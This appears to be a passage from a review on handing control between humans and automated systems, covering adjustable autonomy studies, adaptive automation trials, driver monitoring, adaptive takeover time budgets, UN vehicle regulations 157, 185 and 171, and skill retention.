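Alexander, Herbert and Kelly argue in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* that people under pressure will certainly step outside the roles designers have defined for them. A safety analysis that considers only whether operators perform or fail to perform listed actions leaves out anything else they might do. Error-probability methods also have trouble with improvised actions because they start from a list of tasks.

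The software that shares control has the same limitation. For example, a car may be steering itself along a motorway when the driver sees debris ahead and pushes the wheel slightly to the left, intending only to help the car around it. If the software treats the push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, it steers back towards the debris while the driver steers away. If it treats the push as a takeover, it stops steering, and the driver may let go a second later, believing the car is still in control. In both cases the software follows its rules correctly but wrongly estimates who is in control. A wheel weight makes this error last longer, because the software still registers an attentive driver when the driver may not be watching.

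Opposing commands can also come from the software. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, a unit that supplied flight data began sending false values, the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took control. About two minutes after the false data began, the flight-control computers, still active while he flew manually, responded to it by pitching the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and less than three minutes later they pitched it down again. The pilots corrected each dive within 20 seconds, but 12 people were seriously injured. The captain chose to leave the second autopilot off so that he could react faster to another dive, and he flew by his colleague's display because he didn't trust his own.

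On Qantas 32, the software recommended the fuel transfer but left the crew to carry it out. If it could have opened the valves itself, the pilots would have had to notice the transfer and stop it while handling dozens of other faults. Improvising is much easier when the software only gives advice than when it acts on its own model of the situation.

Giving the software more freedom to adapt doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Alexander and colleagues point out that people working near an autonomous system have to predict what it will do, so a system can be too clever and flexible to be safe. If the operator and the software improvise at the same time, neither can rely on what the other usually does.

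### Adjustable autonomy as a means of resilience

In *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control*, Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009) propose making adaptation part of the design. They define resilience as the ability to keep or recover a stable state after a disturbance. A system with several ways to divide the work has more options when something unexpected happens. The robot can do more if the operator is busy, and the operator can take over if the robot gets stuck. They want both the robot and the operator to be able to change the level of autonomy.

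They suggest two measures for deciding when to change. The recovery rate is the share of errors that either partner corrects:

$$PR = \frac{\text{human and robot errors that either of them corrected}}{\text{all human and robot errors}}$$

If the two made 30 errors and corrected 24, the rate would be 80%. The measure counts the errors people correct, which a human error probability leaves out. But it weights all errors equally, so a team that corrected 29 small errors and failed to correct one that wrecked the vehicle would score 97%.

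The second measure, the anticipation rate, is the share of "affordances" that the system uses successfully or correctly identifies as hidden or false. Affordances are the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer, such as a road that a robot can follow. A ditch that a robot mistakes for a road is a false affordance.

Zieba and colleagues tested simplified versions of both measures on a simulated ground vehicle. Operators either steered it throughout (teleoperation), let it drive and took over when it had trouble (traded control), or planned a route for it to follow (shared control). In some runs the vehicle had to avoid every obstacle, and in others it could cross some of them but would be damaged by doing so.

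With traded control, operators took over at 38.1% of the estimated trouble spots in one condition and 13.1% in the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which condition was which. With shared control, they had to take over at most 3.1% of the time. Instead they prevented trouble by placing route points in advance, at about 75% of the trouble spots when the vehicle had to avoid every obstacle and 15% when it didn't. Missions went best when the operator planned and the robot drove. Zieba and colleagues conclude that no single mode suits every situation or operator, and that recovery and anticipation complement each other.

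The results are preliminary, and the paper doesn't report how many people took part. The researchers counted each takeover as a recovery, so an operator who took control unnecessarily would have raised the score. The operators planned with a map that showed the obstacles, so the experiment tested how well people handled known difficulties, not the unforeseen events that are the main argument for resilience. In a new situation, the software may not recognise that an error has occurred, so it can't use the recovery rate to decide when to hand over.

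Each change of mode is also a handover, with the usual demands on the operator. A system that switches often to stay flexible could leave the operator less sure of who is doing what. Zieba and colleagues try to limit this by having the operator and robot share what they perceive and intend. For example, the robot could report that it has found a road and plans to follow it, and the operator could reply that it isn't a road. This would let the operator explain an improvised action before the software misinterprets it. The operator of a slow or stationary robot has time for this exchange, unlike a driver who has just seen debris on a motorway.

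## Trials and rules for handover designs that allow for operator failure

Some operators will be slow, sleepy, out of practice or absent when the system hands over control, whatever their instructions. Designers can plan for this, but most of their solutions drop one assumption about the operator and rely more heavily on another.

| Design | What it stops assuming | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
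| Software starts the transfer | An overloaded operator will ask for help | The operator will notice the change |
| Driver monitoring | Drivers stay attentive without prompting | A warning restores attention |
| Adaptive time budget | All drivers need the same time | The driver will answer eventually |
| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Someone will answer | There is an acceptable place to stop |
| Practice and training | Skill survives without use | Practice resembles the emergency |

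### Who starts the handover

An overloaded operator may delegate late, partly because delegating is itself work. People also tend to misjudge their own workload and performance, according to research cited in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022). In adaptive automation, the software decides when to take over a task or return it, so the handover does not rely on the operator's judgement.

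*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), a study for NASA, compared the two approaches. Seventeen students kept the water in two simulated reservoirs between set levels, clicked on a bar when it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. Software could take over the gauges either when the student pressed a key or when the student's performance fell below a set standard.

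| Who started the transfers | Share of high gauges reset | Screen updates with gauges automated | Accidental key presses per 100 automated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, in both directions | 86% | 19 | 1.4 |
| Software took the gauges, student took them back | 93% | 53 | 6.1 |
| Software, in both directions | 87% | 30 | 9.4 |

The handover method made no significant difference to control of the reservoirs, the main task. Software that took over the gauges but left the student to take them back improved performance on the secondary tasks, mostly because the gauges stayed automated for longer. Students were also more likely to make a mode error, pressing a gauge key while the software was handling the gauges. These errors were most common when the software both took over the gauges and handed them back.

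Accidental key presses were harmless in this experiment. Leaving a task to software that has just handed it back is the opposite mistake and a more dangerous one, but the count of accidental key presses did not include it.

In a second experiment, with 18 students, the software signalled when to switch but left the student to press the key. If the student ignored the signal, later signals changed the colour of the display from white through blue, green and yellow to red. Mode errors no longer differed significantly between this method and the one in which the software took over the gauges by itself. That result doesn't establish that errors fell, although Montgomery's summary presents it as a reduction. The experiment also didn't test the colours separately, so it can't show whether escalation helped.

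Switching less readily seemed to help, but the gain in points was no longer significant after an adjustment for a bias in the scoring. When the software waited for performance to stay beyond the limit for two consecutive updates before switching, average scores rose from 1,377 to 1,577 points, while the share of gauges reset fell only from 93.1% to 91.5%. The scoring favoured keeping gauges manual because students earned no points for those that the software reset.

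*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reports a more encouraging trial. Participants supervised a simulated uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicle, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. In the adaptive condition, software began identifying targets for them only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes. Participants in this condition then noticed more changes than those who had no help and those whose help came on regardless of performance. Both kinds of help reduced workload.

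Software may need tens of seconds or many minutes to reliably measure a decline in an operator's performance. That delay could be acceptable for an operator directing slow robots, but it is too long for a driver with seven seconds to take over. Physiological signals such as brain activity respond faster, though movement and other interference can distort them.

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The effects on situation awareness and workload were mixed. Workload tended to be lower than with manual control but could be higher than with fixed automation, because operators had to keep track of the changes in automation.

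The reviewers caution that many of the studies used simplified desktop simulations and inexperienced participants. Some compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so they couldn't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having any automation. The research also gave little guidance on where to set the threshold for switching. If an operator's performance hovers around the threshold, the software may switch back and forth.

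Operators generally preferred to start the changes themselves. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that software could ask permission to take over a task, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. Asking permission protects the operator's authority but fails if the operator is too busy to answer. An announced takeover can still go ahead in that case, but the operator's silence may mean that they haven't noticed the announcement.

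Letting software start the transfer therefore adds confusion about who is in control. A test should measure what operators do just after each switch, as well as their average performance. The design would fail if operators handled their main task better but more often neglected a task the software had just returned.

### Checking the driver

Software can also try to detect when a driver is becoming unfit to take over. The EU has required an advanced driver distraction warning system in all newly registered cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050* (2026).

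In a typical camera-based system, software locates the driver's head and eyes and estimates where the driver is looking. A timer runs while the driver looks away from the road. The EU system switches on automatically above 20 km/h and allows shorter glances above 50 km/h, according to Infostart's *Új szabályok élesedtek, nálunk is kötelezők lesznek ezek az eszközök* (2026). It can warn with a light, a sound or a vibration in the steering wheel.

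A camera can also monitor for sleepiness by tracking eye closure. Many cars instead have a system that estimates drowsiness from steering, movement within the lane, pedal use or time at the wheel. This works poorly when the car is driving itself, because steering, lane position and speed then reflect the software's driving. Only the time since the journey began still applies to the driver, and it doesn't show how well they had slept beforehand.

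Gaze is also an imperfect sign of attention, because a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away, for example to watch a film. The system instead has to judge whether the driver is awake and able to return to driving, which is harder to infer from gaze.

False alarms are a particular problem because most drivers are fit to drive most of the time. Suppose a driver is dangerously sleepy in 1% of the minutes that a camera checks. The camera detects 90% of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. The share of alarms that are genuine is

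$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

More than five in six alarms would be false, even though the camera misses only a tenth of the sleepy minutes. These figures are invented, but they show why drivers can learn to ignore even a sensitive monitor. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the camera would miss more sleepy drivers.

Escalating warnings are meant to deal with drivers who ignore the first one. The Tesla drivers described earlier triggered fewer escalations as they learned to nudge the wheel, but they were not necessarily watching the road more. Nudging the wheel is less likely to work with a camera-based system, but drivers could still learn to glance up just often enough to reset the timer.

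Monitoring therefore subjects drivers to false alarms and some loss of privacy. Infostart reports that the EU rules limit the loss of privacy by requiring that the data stay in a closed system and be used only as far as the warnings require. Researchers could test a monitor by staging a hazard for drivers it classifies as attentive and drivers it classifies as inattentive. If both groups missed the hazard equally often, the monitor would have failed, even if it tracked their eyes accurately.

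### Adapting the time budget

Warning a driver doesn't help if there is too little time to respond. Since drivers differ, Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer:

$$\text{Time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

Liang and colleagues consider the driver's physical readiness and gaze the best-supported inputs for the prediction. For example, a car could allow more time if the driver is holding a phone. Traffic and other features of the situation can improve the estimate. Heart rate and brain activity might reveal a driver's mental state, but Liang and colleagues treat them as optional because they are harder to measure and interpret.

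Suppose the car's estimated takeover time is three seconds for one driver and five for another, who is holding a phone in heavy traffic. Adding a six-second buffer gives them time budgets of 9 and 11 seconds. At 110 km/h, the car must request the takeover 275 metres before the hazard for the first driver and 336 metres for the second.

If the second driver actually takes eight seconds, only three remain after the first input, less than the four seconds that met the collision limit in one of the experiments described earlier. The buffer absorbs prediction errors, but doing so leaves less time to manoeuvre.

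The car also has to detect the hazard early enough to give the driver the budgeted time. If its sensors first recognise an obstacle 250 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 8.2 seconds, which is less than either budget. Predicting the driver's response more accurately would not add any time. Adaptive budgets are therefore more useful for a motorway exit or mapped roadworks than for a load that has just fallen from a truck.

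Liang and colleagues describe research on adaptive budgets as emerging. Researchers usually calculate the buffer after a takeover, when they know how long the driver took, but a car has to set it beforehand. How the buffer should vary with traffic, age or workload still needs systematic testing. There is evidence that one fixed budget doesn't suit every situation. For example, one study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h, though this doesn't show that software can set a better budget.

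The main drawback is that slower drivers get earlier requests, some for hazards that disappear before the car arrives. A fair test would compare adaptive budgets with a fixed budget of the same average length, because the adaptive version might otherwise do better simply by giving everyone more time. The adaptive version would fail the test if the slowest drivers still took over too late as often as they did with the fixed budget.

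### Regulation 157: stopping if nobody answers

A longer time budget can't protect a driver who never responds. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a car with an automated lane-keeping system to be able to handle a driver's failure to respond. The regulation has been in force since 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes later amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes.

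When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. The situation may be planned, such as the driver's motorway exit, or unplanned, such as bad weather or missing lane markings. The car must immediately suspend any activity on its built-in displays that isn't related to driving, such as a film, but it doesn't stop a film playing on the driver's own phone.

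If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, but it doesn't have to wait if it has a severe failure.

The ten-second rule sets how long the car normally keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It is not evidence that every driver can do so in that time. Unlike the take-back rule in Lemma 1, a fixed wait is easy to test and doesn't require the car to estimate how likely a particular driver is to respond.

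The rule also does not guarantee ten seconds before a hazard. If the car could avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more, the risk counts as imminent under the regulation, and the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre. From 130 km/h, braking at that rate takes 130 metres. A stationary object closer than this is less than 3.6 seconds away, so the regulation requires the software to respond instead of relying on a driver who may have been watching a film.

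Suppose a car at 130 km/h waits the full ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s². It travels 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking. A car that has to stop before a known point must therefore issue its request more than half a kilometre in advance, or slow down while it waits.

### Where a vehicle can stop

Regulation 157 makes stopping more acceptable by allowing the automation to operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A car that slows on such a road is unlikely to block a pedestrian crossing or meet traffic head-on. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page updated in May 2026, likewise describes these systems as driving on "motorway-type roads".

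A car that has stopped can still be in danger. The stopping places in the regulation include a hard shoulder and the car's own lane, which offer very different protection. A car that stops in its lane relies on the drivers behind it instead of its own driver, and they may not avoid it in time, as the BlueCruise crashes showed. The ability to change lanes is therefore an important safety improvement if it lets the car reach a hard shoulder.

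Stopping safely is easier for some other systems. A delivery robot can often wait on a pavement, and a Waymo car that loses its connection to remote staff can pull over. A spacecraft in no immediate danger can keep its equipment in a safe state until engineers respond.

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait as a car can at the roadside, because its wings need airspeed to hold it up. The nearest equivalent is stable flight, which a pilot or an automated system has to maintain. The pilots of Air France 447 had to keep flying while they worked out what was wrong, and the Qantas 32 crew had time to think only because their damaged aircraft could still circle.

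In June 2026 a UN forum adopted Regulation 185, a broader set of rules for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must use a documented safety case and tests to show that their systems manage transitions and fallback manoeuvres at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" would. The regulation doesn't rely on fixed performance figures. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules take effect in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected them to take effect within about a month of adoption.

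This approach can cover roads that a motorway rule would suit poorly, but it depends more on the quality of each manufacturer's evidence. A safety case based on tests of alert volunteers who all take over in time would provide little evidence of what the car does when its driver is asleep.

Minimal-risk manoeuvres delay the journey and can obstruct traffic. Drivers may also become less willing to respond if they learn that the car will stop by itself. A test needs to include drivers who never respond and drivers who wake halfway through the manoeuvre and grab the wheel. The design fails if the car stops somewhere other drivers can't reasonably avoid it, or if a late takeover turns a controlled stop into a swerve.

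### Regulation 171: supervised assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which the official text on EUR-Lex classes as Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the car must detect a disengaged driver and respond to one who has become unavailable. Most of the time, though, the system still depends on the driver catching errors that the software hasn't recognised.

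In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft "02 series" of amendments that would let the software do more, and sent it for a vote in June. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a critical article by a European road-safety group, cars could start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a related proposal from April under which cars would not have to prompt drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

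GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China and Norway asked for evidence about the safety of the earlier versions. Norway welcomed stronger driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and software-initiated manoeuvres would bring these systems too close to automated driving. The head of the task force replied that each new series added uses rather than correcting safety defects. This reasonably explains why the rules changed, but it doesn't show that drivers can supervise the new uses. In May the working party adopted further changes, some for a vote in November.

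Dropping the requirement to hold the wheel may do little to weaken checks on attention, since the Tesla study showed how easily drivers can satisfy the requirement. But drivers with their hands off the wheel have to reach further for it in an emergency, and may be holding something. Letting the software start an overtaking manoeuvre also removes a moment when the driver had to decide whether it was safe to overtake.

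The drawback of this design is that drivers have less to do but must supervise just as carefully. Researchers could test it by having a simulated car start to overtake unsafely while the driver's eyes are on the road. If many drivers let it continue, the camera and the legal duty to supervise would not have made up for the missing confirmation.

### Keeping skill alive

A driver who responds in time still has to know what to do. One way to preserve skill is to return work to the operator regularly while the automation is functioning. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which nonprofessionals flew a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engines. Some participants periodically had to monitor the engines themselves, while others never did. After a period of manual monitoring, participants were about 66% better at detecting automation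 failures.

The improvement is large, but the reviewers found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failure. The study measured detection over a short period, not whether someone could fly the aircraft after months of relying on software. The manual period may have reminded participants to watch the engines without teaching them a skill.

Practice on the real system also exposes people to the errors that automation was supposed to prevent. Suppose a system produces 10 emergency takeovers per million hours, and regular practice reduces the share that end in an accident from 50% to 25%. Practice then prevents 2.5 accidents per million hours. If operators spend 5% of those hours practising, practice reduces accidents overall only if manual control causes fewer than 50 extra accidents per million hours of manual control, since 5% of 50 is 2.5.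 Simulators avoid this risk, but they cost money and may leave out what makes a real emergency difficult.

Training can include automation failures. O'Hara and Higgins recommend teaching operators how automation degrades, how to recognise this, and how the crew's roles change when it happens. They report that experiencing such failures in a simulator helps operators deal with them. This fits what Manzey and colleagues found with automated aids. However, the hands-on driver training mentioned earlier made takeovers faster without improving where drivers looked.

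Reducing automation in stages might ease the return to manual control. For example, a car could hand back the steering first and keep managing speed until the driver had settled. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from experiments that compared fixed levels of automation. In one driving experiment described by O'Hara and Higgins, an aid that guided the steering continuously harmed lane-keeping more than aids that left some of the steering to the driver.

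They also describe a 2001 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which students coped more consistently with the failure of an aid that only guided their search for faults than with that of more automated versions. But their 2002 experiment, described earlier, favoured the more automated aid, so less automation doesn't always prepare operators better for failure. Neither experiment tested a gradual handover. Each extra stage also gives the driver another chance to misunderstand who controls what, and there isn't time for stages when a handover is urgent.

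Operators should be tested months after practice or training, without warning, on a failure they haven't rehearsed. If trained operators took the controls sooner than untrained ones but chose the wrong action just as often, the programme would not have improved the kind of thinking that airline pilots struggled with most in tests by Casner and colleagues.
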